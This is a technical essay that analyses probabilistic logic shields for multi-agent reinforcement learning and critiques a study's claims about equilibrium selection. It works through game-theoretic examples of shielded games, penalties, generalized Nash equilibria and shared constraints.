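In a game small enough to solve by hand, anyone can check whether shielded agents have reached an equilibrium. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2025) reports experiments with three such games and a larger grid world. The shields change the probabilities of actions instead of enforcing an absolute safety guarantee, and are used to promote cooperation as well as to prevent harm. Chatterji and Acar conclude that shields are an effective mechanism for "equilibrium selection", meaning determining which of a game's several equilibria the agents reach.

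### Shields that change probabilities

Yang, Marra and colleagues designed these shields for a single agent that can't be certain which actions are safe, for example because its sensors are noisy (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, 2023). The designer writes the safety rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In one example, a car's sensors indicate an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

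The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) π(a|s) / P(safe|s).

Here π is the agent's own policy, called the base policy, and π⁺ is the shielded policy. The denominator, P(safe|s), is the average safety of the base policy's actions, weighted by how often it takes them.

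Suppose a car in the crossing game yields with probability 0.3 and goes with probability 0.7. Yielding is always safe, and going is safe with probability 0.2, so the base policy is safe with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The shielded car yields with probability 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, and goes with probability 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. This raises its probability of being safe to about 0.75.

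Reweighting can never lower safety, because it adds the variance of the actions' safety ratings divided by the old safety, and a variance is never negative. In the example, the increase is 0.134/0.44, or about 0.31. If every rating is either 0 or 1, reweighting removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, like a pre-posed shield.

The ratings usually concern only the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that a ProbLog program can look further ahead if it includes future transitions, but these may be cumbersome to specify exactly. Without them, the shield has no equivalent of a central shield's winning region, so an agent can take a series of highly rated steps into a state where it can't avoid harm.

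During training, the learner updates the shielded policy rather than the base policy, and receives a penalty of −log P(safe|s), computed for the shielded policy. Chatterji and Acar applied this method to several agents at once, each with its own shield and copy of PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They also wrote a Q-learning version and proved that it converges for a single learner under restrictive conditions.

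In a preliminary test, one agent had to balance a pole on a cart while staying near the centre of the track. PPO's safety was about 0.88 without a shield and almost perfect with one, but it earned more reward without the shield. Most of the Q-learners already had safety above 0.9 without a shield, and adding one made no significant difference to it.

### What the guarantee covers

Chatterji and Acar prove that a shielded joint policy is at least as safe as the base joint policy, meaning that in every reachable state, each agent's shielded policy has at least as high a safety probability as its base policy, measured by that agent's own shield. This follows from applying the single-agent result to each agent in turn.

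This guarantee is much weaker than that of a central shield. It concerns expected safety and, as the paper acknowledges, does not make every step safe. If each of an agent's actions is safe with probability 0.75, the agent gets through ten steps without an unsafe action only about 6% of the time. If both cars in the crossing game use the shielded policy from the example, they crash in about 10% of crossings, compared with 49% without shields, whereas a central shield would prevent every crash.

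The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of each shield's ratings. Suppose two robots meet head-on and crash if both choose the north side or both choose the south side. Robot 1 goes north 90% of the time and robot 2 only 10%, so they crash in 18% of their encounters. If both robots then get a shield that rates north as 90% safe and south as 10% safe, robot 1 goes north about 99% of the time and robot 2 half the time. Each robot is now safer by its own shield's ratings, but they crash in half of their encounters.

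The paper also claims that the joint policy becomes strictly safer whenever an agent's base policy violates its shield, but this is not always true. For example, if a shield rates every action as 70% safe, the ratings have zero variance and the policy stays the same.

"Safe" has a broader meaning here than in the earlier sections. Chatterji and Acar define safe learning as maximising compliance with a set of formal specifications, which can include social norms and equilibrium conditions. In several of their experiments, the "unsafe" action is the less cooperative one.

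### Stag Hunt

In Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 4 if both choose Stag and 2 if both choose Hare. A player who hunts the stag alone does worst. The game has three equilibria: both play Stag, both play Hare, or each independently plays Stag 60% of the time. The agents played 25 games per episode, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

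| Agents | Reward per game | Probability of Stag |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.99 ± 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shield that bars Hare | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shield for the mixed equilibrium | 2.63 ± 0.43 | 0.58 |

The unshielded agents reached the worse of the two pure equilibria. With the first shield, both agents reliably played Stag because the shield gives Hare a safety rating of 0, which left them no alternative. Their reward of 4.00 therefore follows from the payoff table without any learning.

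The result for the mixed equilibrium is harder to explain. The shield compares each agent's last 50 actions with the target of 60% Stag and 40% Hare. Suppose an agent has played Stag in 45 of them, or 90%. Its share of Stag is then 30 percentage points too high, and its share of Hare 30 points too low. The published program uses only the size of each difference, not its direction, so it rates both actions as 70% safe, and reweighting changes nothing. The penalty doesn't depend on the agent's choice either, so it can't steer learning toward either action. The two differences are always equal in size when there are only two actions, so the shield as printed should have no effect.

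Yet these agents clearly behaved differently from the unshielded ones, so the code presumably computes the differences in some other way. Even then, playing Stag 58% of the time would not show that the agents had reached the mixed equilibrium. An agent that plays Stag 30 times in a row and then Hare 20 times plays Stag 60% of the time, but a partner who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

### Centipede

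In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. In this version, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time a player continues. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If both continue through all 50 rounds of two turns each, they split the final pot of 201 and get 100.5 each.

| Learning algorithm | Return without a shield | Return with a shield |
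|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.83 ± 35.81 | 100.50 ± 0.00 |
| Q-learning, mostly greedy choices | 34.70 ± 46.53 | 100.50 ± 0.00 |
| Q-learning, softmax choices | 30.10 ± 38.61 | 100.50 ± 0.00 |

The shield prevents agents from stopping, so the shielded agents played the full game from the start of training. The deviations without a shield are large because some pairs learned to cooperate and others stopped early.

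Chatterji and Acar attribute part of the unshielded agents' difficulty to exploration. When both players choose at random, they get through each round with probability 1/4, so their chance of reaching the tenth round is about 4 in a million. The agents therefore almost never see the large rewards that come from continuing. The shield solves this problem whatever the players' incentives are.

The incentives in this version differ from those in a standard Centipede game, where the last player does better by stopping than by continuing. Expecting this, the player before would rather stop first, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player stops immediately. Chatterji and Acar describe stopping immediately as the equilibrium and as the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does.

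With these payoffs, the last player faces a pot of 199 and receives 100.5 either by stopping (199/2 + 1) or by continuing. Stopping earlier pays less, so if both players always continue, neither can gain by deviating. Always continuing is therefore an equilibrium, though only a weak one because the last player is indifferent. Stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, but it is not a dominant strategy, because against a partner who always continues it pays the first player 1.5 instead of 100.5.

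The game would become the standard one if stopping transferred 2 instead of 1. The last player would then gain 1 by stopping, and backward reasoning would lead the first player to stop immediately, with payoffs of 2.5 and −1.5. The shielded agents would still continue to the end and earn 100.5 each, because the shield's rule doesn't depend on the payoffs. The table would show the same result for them, but that result would no longer be an equilibrium.

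### A public goods game

The third game has a clearer conflict between individual and collective interests. Two players each start with 2 coins and either invest them or keep them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally. The payoffs for f = 1.5 are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 invests | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
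| **Player 1 keeps** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Keeping the coins always pays 0.5 more than investing them, so the only equilibrium is for both players to keep them, even though both would be better off if both invested. The equilibrium is the same for any factor between 1 and 2. Playing a fixed series of 25 games, as the agents did, doesn't change it either. Both players would keep their coins in the last game whatever had happened before, so they would have no reason to invest in the game before it, and so on back to the start.

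In the experiment, the factor varied randomly from game to game, with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the agents saw its current value before choosing. The shield estimated the mean from past games and favoured investing if the estimate was at least 1. It was strongest when the current factor was close to the mean.

Chatterji and Acar report that unshielded agents responded to the current factor, keeping their coins when it was below 1 and investing them when it was above 2. Shielded agents cooperated more consistently, especially when the average factor was between 1 and 2, and their rewards varied less. When the average factor was 0.5, the shielded agents correctly learned to keep their coins. They earned slightly less than the unshielded agents because they missed the chance to invest in the games with a factor above 2, which were about 7% of the total.

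For an average between 1 and 2, the rational strategy is to keep the coins, although the paper says it would be mixed. At an average of 1.5, the shield therefore steers the agents away from the expected game's only Nash equilibrium, whereas the paper describes it as guiding them towards that equilibrium. The resulting outcome is better for both agents and may well be what a designer wants.

### Hunting stags on a grid

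In Markov Stag Hunt, two agents move around a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants for 200 steps. Harvesting a plant earns 2. If both agents reach the stag on the same step, each earns 10, but an agent that reaches it alone loses 2.

The researchers compared two shields. The weak shield acts only when both agents are next to the stag, and favours moving onto it. The strong shield also favours approaching the stag from anywhere on the grid and waiting beside it until the other agent arrives. The table gives totals for both agents, so each successful hunt counts twice.

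| Agents | Plants | Successful stag hunts | Solo hunts | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16.1 ± 5.8 |
| Weak shield | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 79.8 ± 38.3 |
| Strong shield | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393.1 ± 65.3 |

The counts come from training and the returns from separate evaluation runs. With the strong shield, the pair caught a stag about once every five steps, which accounted for nearly all of their reward. But the shield contains a complete hunting strategy, so the experiment mainly shows that the strategy works and that the agents follow it.

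The weak shield leaves more for the agents to learn, because they have to reach the stag by themselves, so its fivefold gain in return is more interesting. Some of that gain may come from pairs that wander next to the stag by chance, and running untrained agents with the same shield would show how much. The shielded agents also hunted alone two to three times as often as the unshielded ones. The game penalises solo hunts, so agents that were "safer" by the shield's measure took more of the game's built-in risks. A conventional safety specification might well have forbidden these hunts.

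Chatterji and Acar also tried groups of two to five agents on the same grid. Larger shielded groups cooperated more than smaller ones, while unshielded groups continued to harvest plants. A hunt still needed only two agents, so larger groups had more chances to form a pair, which could explain at least part of this trend.

### When only some agents have shields

A shield's designer may control only some of the agents, so it would be useful if these agents could influence the rest. An experiment with five agents tested this by varying the number with shields from zero to five. It compared agents that learned fully separately, agents that shared a critic (the network that estimates future reward), and agents that shared both the critic and the actor (the network that chooses actions).

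In the public goods game, the shielded agents always invested. More shields led to more cooperation, and to higher average reward when the factor averaged between 1 and 5. Some of the increase in cooperation is automatic, because if three of the five agents must invest, at least 60% of the group's choices are cooperative even if the other two learn nothing from them. The relevant measure is how often the unshielded agents cooperate.

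Sharing the actor had the largest effect. At an average factor of 0.5, where investing loses money for everyone, agents that shared an actor still cooperated more than those in the other arrangements. The shielded agents evidently changed the shared network, and the unshielded agents acted on it even when doing so reduced their own rewards. Someone else's unshielded agent, with its own network, would not be influenced this way.

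Average rewards also don't show how rewards differ between shielded and unshielded agents. Suppose each of the five agents has one coin, the factor is 2.5, and only the three shielded agents invest. Each agent receives 1.5 from the pot of 7.5, so the shielded agents finish with 1.5 and the two that kept their coins finish with 2.5. All five have more than the 1 they would have had if nobody had invested, but the unshielded agents gain the most. If only one agent is shielded, it finishes with 0.5, half of what it started with.

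The same pattern appeared in Markov Stag Hunt. The number of successful hunts rose with the number of shields in all three arrangements. With just two shielded agents, the group that shared an actor did much better than the others. Agents that shared both networks but had no shields did worst of all.

In the Stag Hunt, shielded agents could also influence the others through incentives. If a partner reliably hunts the stag, joining the hunt is the best response, and an unshielded independent learner could discover this from its own rewards. In the public goods game with five agents, keeping the coins earns an agent more whenever the factor is below 5, however many of the others invest. A few shielded agents could therefore move a Stag Hunt to its better equilibrium, but they can't create a cooperative equilibrium in the public goods game.

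### Does the shield select an equilibrium?

The shields reliably produced the outcomes their designers chose. Without a shield, agents in Stag Hunt consistently ended up in the worse equilibrium, and most pairs in Centipede failed to reach the end. With a shield that barred the action leading to the worse outcome, every run produced the better one. Such shields are useful when a designer knows which outcome is best but the learners have trouble finding it.

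However, the shield doesn't find the equilibrium or check that the chosen outcome is one. For Stag Hunt, the researchers solved the game first and built the solution into the shield. Chatterji and Acar prove that, in any game, a shield can make an agent always take a particular action. A set of such shields can enforce any fixed combination of actions, including (go, go) in the crossing game. The table compares the shielded behaviour in each game with the original payoffs.

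| Game | Behaviour under the shield | Best-response gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, Hare barred | Both play Stag | 0 |
| Centipede, stopping barred | Both continue to the end | 0, with the last player indifferent |
| Public goods, factor fixed at 1.5 | Both invest | 0.5 per game |
| Markov Stag Hunt, strong shield | Both approach the stag, wait and hunt together | Not measured |

These gaps are for the original game. If a shield leaves each agent only one action, no agent can deviate, so the agents are trivially in equilibrium in the shielded game.

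The researchers could have tested the claim more directly by removing the shields after training. If the agents kept cooperating, that would show their base policies had learned to cooperate too. Base policies are far from certain to learn this under a shield that permits only one action. The shielded policy and its penalty are then the same whatever the base policy does, so under the published formulas the base policy receives no learning signal. Chatterji and Acar state that such agents still receive one, and the results with shared actors support this, so their code may calculate the update differently from the formulas. Yang and colleagues caution that even in normal use, the base policy is unlikely to match what the agent would have learned without a shield, because training optimises it for use with the shield.

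Removing the shields and letting the agents keep learning would also test whether their incentives sustain the outcome. In Stag Hunt, two agents that had learned to play Stag should keep playing it, because switching to Hare would lower their reward. In the public goods game with a factor of 1.5, they should gradually stop investing.

The best-response gap of the shielded policies in the original game would measure these incentives regardless of what the base policies had learned. Even Markov Stag Hunt is small enough for an exact calculation, because two agents, a stag and two plants can occupy the 25 cells in at most about 9.8 million ways.

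## Theory: how a shield changes the equilibria of a game

A shield changes the game the agents play, so behaviour can be an equilibrium of the shielded game but not of the original, or vice versa. Anyone who claims that shielded agents have reached an equilibrium therefore has to specify which game they mean.

If the shield stays on and nobody can bypass it, the shielded game determines whether an agent would gain by changing its policy. If the designer plans to remove the shield, or the owner of one agent could switch it off, the best-response gap to measure is the one in the original game.

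### The shielded game as a Markov game

Suppose a central shield has an internal memory m and receives the joint choice a in state s. It executes the joint action σ(s, m, a), which is a itself whenever a is safe. A state of the shielded game is then a pair (s, m). The environment moves to s′ with probability P(s, σ(s, m, a), s′), the shield updates its memory, and agent i receives

Rⁱ(s, σ(s, m, a), s′) − c · [σⁱ(s, m, a) ≠ aⁱ].

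The bracket equals 1 if the shield changed agent i's action and 0 otherwise, and c is the penalty for a correction. A pre-posed shield gives each agent fewer actions to choose from in each pair (s, m) instead of replacing the action it chose.

Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, described the same idea before anyone had proposed shields. They call the original game the explicit game and the game that limited agents actually play the implicit game. One of their examples is a mobile robot programmed to stop whenever an obstacle is too close. They note that this excludes behaviour that is often unsafe but could be optimal.

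### Four shields at one crossing

In the crossing game, each car gets 3 if both yield. If only one goes, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get −10 each. The four shields below prevent every crash but lead to different equilibria.

When the separate menus are cautious, each contains only "yield". The outcome (yield, yield) is an equilibrium of the shielded game because neither car has another option, but it is not an equilibrium of the original game. An owner who disabled the shield on one car would gain 2 per crossing, and the crossing would stay safe until the other owner did the same.

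**Right of way for car 1.** Car 1 may go or yield, and car 2 may only yield. Car 1 goes, because going gets it 5 and yielding gets it 3. The payoffs are (5, 1), so the designer has decided which car gets 5 by choosing this shield. This outcome is an equilibrium with or without the shield. Car 2 would not gain by disabling its shield, because going would get it −10 instead of 1.

A right of way does not always lead to an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose car 1 is in no hurry and gets 5 from (yield, yield) but only 3 from going first, while car 2's payoffs stay the same. If the shield gives car 1 the right of way, car 1 yields, and car 2 has to yield as well and gets 3. The only equilibrium of the original game is (yield, go), where car 2 gets 5, but the shield excludes it by giving the right of way to car 1, which prefers to yield.

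A post-posed shield without a penalty lets both cars choose freely and replaces (go, go) with (yield, yield). A car that chooses to go now gets 5 if the other chooses to yield and 3 if the other also chooses to go. A car that chooses to yield gets 3 if the other also chooses to yield and 1 if the other chooses to go. Going is therefore the dominant choice, so both cars always choose to go and the shield always makes them both yield.

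On the road, this looks the same as the result of the cautious menus, but the policies differ. Each car has learned to go at every crossing and relies on the shield to stop it. If the designer removes the shield after training, the cars crash at the first crossing.

Now suppose the same shield subtracts a penalty c from a car's payoff whenever it replaces that car's action. The shielded game has these payoffs.

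| | Car 2 chooses to yield | Car 2 chooses to go |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 chooses to yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Car 1 chooses to go** | 5, 1 | 3 − c, 3 − c |

Going stays dominant when 3 − c is more than 1, which means c is below 2. When c is above 2, a car does better to yield if the other goes, so the game regains the two equilibria in which exactly one car goes. Both are also equilibria of the original game, and in either one the cars would stay safe without the shield. When c = 2, a car is indifferent between going and yielding if the other always goes.

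When c is above 2, there is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other car goes with probability q, the expected payoff is 5 − (2 + c)q for going and 3 − 2q for yielding, which are equal at q = 2/c. At c = 4, each car goes half the time, and removing the shield would cause a crash in a quarter of all crossings. At c = 13, the payoff table is identical to the original one, so the cars have the same incentives as unshielded cars but never crash while the shield is on.

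Safety is the same for every value of c, because the shield always blocks (go, go). Total reward before penalties is also the same, because it is 6 in every safe outcome. Only the choices the cars make before correction show whether the cars depend on the shield.

### The correction rule matters too

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shields change as few agents' actions as possible, so at this crossing they would stop one car instead of both. The rule for selecting that car affects the agents' incentives as much as the penalty does.

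| What the shield does with (go, go) | Payoffs before penalties | Who pays c | Cars for which going is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both cars yield | 3, 3 | Both | Both, if c is below 2 |
| Tosses a coin and makes one car yield | 3, 3 on average | The car that yields | Both, if c is below 4 |
| Always makes car 2 yield | 5, 1 | Car 2 | Car 1, for every c |

With the coin toss, a car that risks correction is penalized only half the time, so the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. With the fixed rule, car 1 in effect has the right of way. If the penalty c is zero, car 2 gets 1 against a car that goes, whether it chooses to yield or the shield makes it yield, so it has no reason to learn to yield by itself. Any positive penalty gives it a reason.

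The probabilistic logic shields in Chatterji and Acar's experiments multiply the probability of each action by a safety rating, then rescale the results to sum to one. If every rating is above zero, an agent can undo this by adjusting its base policy. For example, if going has a rating of 0.2 and yielding a rating of 1, a car can still go half the time by using a base policy of going five times out of six. Without a penalty, the shielded game therefore has the same equilibria as the original, including the unsafe mixed one. Such a shield can still influence which equilibrium the agents learn, and its penalty can change their incentives.

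### After training, without the shield

Experiments with single agents confirm that learners can come to depend on a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without one. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded agent. At regular intervals, each agent also played 1,000 test games without a shield. In these games, the agent trained without a shield was better at avoiding violations and performed best overall.

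Penalizing some agents 100 for every blocked action did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that the penalty came too early. The shield blocked actions that could lead to a violation later, so the agent never encountered the violation and had trouble connecting it to those actions. In the crossing game, the blocked action would cause a crash immediately, so a penalty above 2 is enough to change the incentives. Such a penalty may not be enough where the danger is several steps away.

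*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually, because an agent that loses it suddenly is "overly reliant" on it. The shield acts with a probability p that falls over time. If both cars in the crossing game choose to go, each would get 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10 on average. Going stays dominant until p falls below 11/13, or about 85%. At p = 0.9, both cars would still choose to go, and they would crash in 10% of crossings.

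Fading therefore works here only because it lets the cars crash. A permanent shield with a penalty of c = 13(1 − p) would create the same average payoffs without crashes. The paper recommends fading only for shields that are too conservative, where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. If violations are critical, the shield has to stay on, as Alshiekh and colleagues concluded for a single agent, and depending on it does no harm as long as it works.

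### Does the shielded game have an equilibrium?

A shielded game usually still has an equilibrium. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. If a shield separately restricts each agent to a set of actions that depends only on the current state, the game stays in this class, since each agent just has fewer actions. If the allowed actions also depend on the shield's memory m, the pair (s, m) takes the place of the state s. The theorem also covers a central shield that replaces joint actions, since this too produces a finite Markov game.

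The theorem assumes that every agent can adjust its action probabilities in each state separately. Bowling and Veloso studied games in which agents can't do this and each must choose from a restricted set of policies. In a restricted equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to another policy in its own set.

If the restrictions still allow a Nash equilibrium of the original game, it is also a restricted equilibrium, because the restrictions give no agent any new deviations. This is why (go, yield) stayed an equilibrium when car 1 had the right of way. A restricted equilibrium need not be an equilibrium of the original game, as the cautious menus show. Restricted equilibria may also not exist. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors can't randomise, at least one of them would gain by switching in each of the nine possible outcomes.

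Restrictions can also give one player an advantage. Suppose one player of rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time. Its best strategy is then to play rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/6. The unrestricted player responds by playing scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3, and gets an average payoff of 1/6 per game, compared with zero when neither player is restricted. A shield on only one of two competitors could have a similar effect.

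In a zero-sum or team game, a restriction can never help the agent it applies to, but Bowling and Veloso note that it can in other games. For example, a car that could not yield would get 5 at the crossing, because the other car's best response is to yield.

Bowling and Veloso's most important result is that a game can have no equilibrium even if every restricted set is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its policies. Their counterexample is a zero-sum game with three states in which each player has to use the same action probabilities in every state. In a version with that structure, an intruder takes the left or right corridor into a building and then leaves by the left or right exit, while a guard watches one exit. Neither player can tell the states apart. The guard always catches an intruder who changes sides, but catches one who stays on one side only by watching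 that side.

Let y be the probability with which the intruder goes left at each choice, and u the probability that the guard watches the left exit. The guard catches the intruder with probability

y²u + 2y(1 − y) + (1 − y)²(1 − u).

If u = 1/2, this equals 1/2 + y(1 − y), so the intruder should always go left or always go right, since mixing the two only adds the risk of changing sides. For any other u, one of these two strategies is strictly best. But if the intruder always goes left, the guard should always watch the left exit, and then the intruder should switch to the right. The same reasoning applies if the intruder always goes right, so there is no equilibrium. One would exist if the intruder could toss a coin at the start, remember the result and stay on the chosen side.

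A shield can create this problem if it has a memory that the agents can't observe. In one version of Melcer and colleagues' momentum task, the shield tracked recent movement, but the agents could not see their relative speed. Several states of the shielded game therefore looked the same to them, and they had to use the same action probabilities in each. Fink's theorem doesn't apply to agents limited in this way. Agents also can't ignore the shield's memory when it determines which actions they can choose. To meet Adalat and colleagues' condition for acting without communication, an agent may have to remember past observations.

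Bowling and Veloso prove that a restricted equilibrium exists under any of these conditions:

- The game has only one state, and each agent's set of policies is convex.
- Rewards are discounted, and each agent's set is convex in each state separately, so that the agent can adjust its behaviour in one state without changing it in another.
- No agent's actions affect the next state, and each set is convex.
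- Rewards are discounted and only one agent's actions affect the next state. That agent's set is convex in each state separately, and the other sets are convex.
- All agents have the same reward. The sets then only need to be non-empty and closed.

Separate menus satisfy the condition on discounted rewards. The condition on identical rewards covers cooperative benchmarks like Adalat and colleagues' six tasks, even if agents see only part of the state. The proof is that some joint policy in the permitted set gives the team its highest reward, and no agent can improve on that policy alone. The team may also have much worse equilibria, and the theorem does not show how to avoid them. Bowling and Veloso expect most simplifications that make large learning problems tractable to violate the condition on separate states, because they tie an agent's behaviour in one state to its behaviour in others.

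### When each agent's options depend on the others

A central shield allows car 1 to go if car 2 yields, and car 2 to go if car 1 yields. When testing for equilibrium, we could therefore count only the deviations that would be safe given what the other car does, which gives the generalized Nash equilibrium. Debreu introduced the idea in 1952, and two years later he and Arrow used it to prove that economic equilibria exist. In 1965, Rosen studied the case in which all players share the same constraint. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) surveys the field.

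For a finite game, let S be the set of safe joint actions. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) defines a generalized Nash equilibrium as a joint action a* in S such that

Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(a*) for every agent i and every aᵢ′ with (aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ) in S.

The crossing game has two equilibria, (go, yield) and (yield, go). At (go, yield), car 1 would lose 2 by yielding, and car 2 has no safe alternative to yielding. The outcome (yield, yield) is not an equilibrium because either car could safely do better by going.

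Here the generalized equilibria are also the pure equilibria of the original game, but only because crashing is bad enough for both cars. Suppose car 2 is an armoured truck that gets 2 from a crash. At (go, yield) it gets 1 but could get 2 by going, so (go, yield) is no longer an equilibrium of the original game. It is still a generalized equilibrium because the constraint forbids the crash.

The economist Ichiishi objected in 1983 that a model of this kind is not really a game, because each player must know the others' choices before it knows its own options. If both cars choose at the same moment, it is unclear what stops both from going. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that some mechanism may make the players satisfy the constraint. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* lists agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement as typical answers.

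A shield is a form of outside enforcement, but its designer must specify what it does when both cars choose to go. The cars are then playing an ordinary game, whose equilibria may not be the generalized ones. Without a penalty, the shield that makes both cars yield leads to (yield, yield), which is not a generalized equilibrium. With a penalty above 2, the pure equilibria are exactly the two generalized ones.

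In optimisation, a penalty is exact if it recovers the constrained solutions at a finite size. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) studies how such penalties turn games with linked constraints into standard ones. In an example from *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026), the equilibria of the penalised games stop changing once the penalty parameter is above 1/√2. The threshold of 2 at the crossing is similar, except that the mixed equilibrium keeps changing as the penalty grows.

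### Safe sets with gaps

Generalized equilibria don't always exist. The classic existence theorem, as Facchinei and Kanzow state it, requires each player's permitted set to be convex and to change continuously with the others' choices. Rosen's version requires the shared set of permitted joint choices to be convex. *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (2022) weakens the conditions on the players' objectives but still assumes a convex shared set.

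Absolute safety fails these conditions even at the crossing. If the cars go with independent probabilities g₁ and g₂, they never crash only if g₁g₂ = 0. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this, but at their midpoint, (½, ½), the cars crash a quarter of the time. Each car's permitted set also changes discontinuously with the other's policy. If car 1 never goes, car 2 can go with any probability, but if car 1 goes even once in a million crossings, car 2 may never go.

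The crossing has generalized equilibria anyway, but a slightly larger game may have none. Suppose two robots each choose one of three stations arranged in a circle. Robot 1 wants to be at the same station as robot 2, and robot 2 wants to be one station ahead of robot 1. Safety forbids robot 2 from being one station behind. Whenever the robots are together, robot 2 can safely move ahead, and whenever robot 2 is ahead, robot 1 can safely join it, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Randomising doesn't produce one either. If both robots randomise, some combination of their choices is unsafe. If only one does, it would do better by always choosing the station it prefers.

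If the shield specifies a replacement for each unsafe combination of actions, the game becomes an ordinary finite one, so it has an equilibrium. The robots can then randomise freely, because the shield replaces any unsafe combination they choose.

Many papers avoid the gaps by limiting an expected total cost instead of forbidding events. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei et al., 2023) studies two-player zero-sum games in which the players' combined expected cost must stay within a budget. At a constrained Nash equilibrium, as the paper defines it, any change by one player either breaks the budget or brings that player no benefit. Each player moves through its own states and generates its own cost, so the shared limit applies to a sum of two separate quantities, and the permitted set is convex. This approach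 suits limits on fuel or electricity use. It doesn't suit collisions, because a collision depends on what both cars do at the same moment and can't be written as the sum of a cost for each car.

Imposing one shared constraint on all players can also create an equilibrium. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) discusses a pollution game between countries that may have no equilibrium when each country has its own constraint. A treaty that makes all the countries responsible for one shared constraint can guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and any equilibrium of the game without the treaty is still an equilibrium with it.

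### Traffic lights

Neither pure equilibrium at the crossing is fair, and in the mixed equilibrium the cars sometimes crash. Roth's lecture notes on game theory, *NETS 412* (2017), describe the usual solution, a traffic light.

A light that signals one car, chosen at random, to go and the other to yield gives each car an average payoff of 3. Neither car has a reason to disobey, because each can infer from its own signal what the other will do, and both possible outcomes are equilibria. This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions in which each player does best to take the action a device draws for it if the others do the same. No pair of independent policies could produce this distribution, because cars that each went half the time independently would crash in a quarter of crossings.

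Obeying the light stays worthwhile as long as it shows red to both cars in at most 11 out of 15 crossings. This limit comes from the same calculation as for the mixed equilibrium, because a driver who sees red has to weigh the chance that the other driver is also waiting.

A shield that tosses a coin whenever both cars choose to go can produce the same traffic as a light. With a penalty below 4, both cars always choose to go, and the toss determines which one does. But these cars would crash without their shield, whereas cars that have learned to follow a light remain safe without enforcement. A light and a shield can be combined, so that the light coordinates the cars and the shield stops any car that ignores it. Adalat and colleagues' switching between contracts could also work like a light if it gave each car priority in half the episodes, although their method chooses contracts by team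 reward, not fairness.

### Who bears the burden of a shared constraint

The right of way at the crossing settled safety and equilibrium, but the designer still had to choose who gains. The same problem arises with generalized equilibria, because a game can have infinitely many of them. In an example from Facchinei and Kanzow, player 1 wants 1 unit of a resource and player 2 wants 1/2, but together they may use only 1. Each player's cost is the square of the difference between what it gets and what it wants. Any split that uses the whole unit and gives neither player more than it wants is an equilibrium, so player 1 can get anything from 1/2 to 1, and player 2 gets the rest.

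Rosen's normalized equilibrium selects one of these points by fixing the ratio between the players' Lagrange multipliers on the shared constraint. With equal multipliers, the players divide the shortfall equally and get 3/4 and 1/4. Doubling player 2's cost function leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but the same rule then selects 2/3 and 1/3, so the selected point depends on the units in which we measure each player's cost. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) treats dynamic games of this kind, where a designer can also select an equilibrium by another criterion.

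*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning algorithm to set the ratio. In its opening example, which is similar to the crossing, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package, and a constraint against collisions doesn't determine which should wait. The paper's method, LiRA, uses a common penalty weight λ, which rises while the total shared cost exceeds its budget and falls when the cost is below it. Each of the N agents also has a responsibility share ρᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. Agent i trains on its own reward minus Nλρᵢ times the shared cost. With equal shares, every agent has the same penalty weight λ, which is the standard approach.

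In the resource example, each player gives up a fraction ρᵢ of the total shortfall of 1/2. Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 therefore lead to the split of 2/3 and 1/3, and varying the shares produces every equilibrium in the range. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the game is suitably convex and the same constraints stay binding, each set of shares leads to one equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares. As the shares vary, the binding costs stay at their budgets, but the agents' total reward can change.

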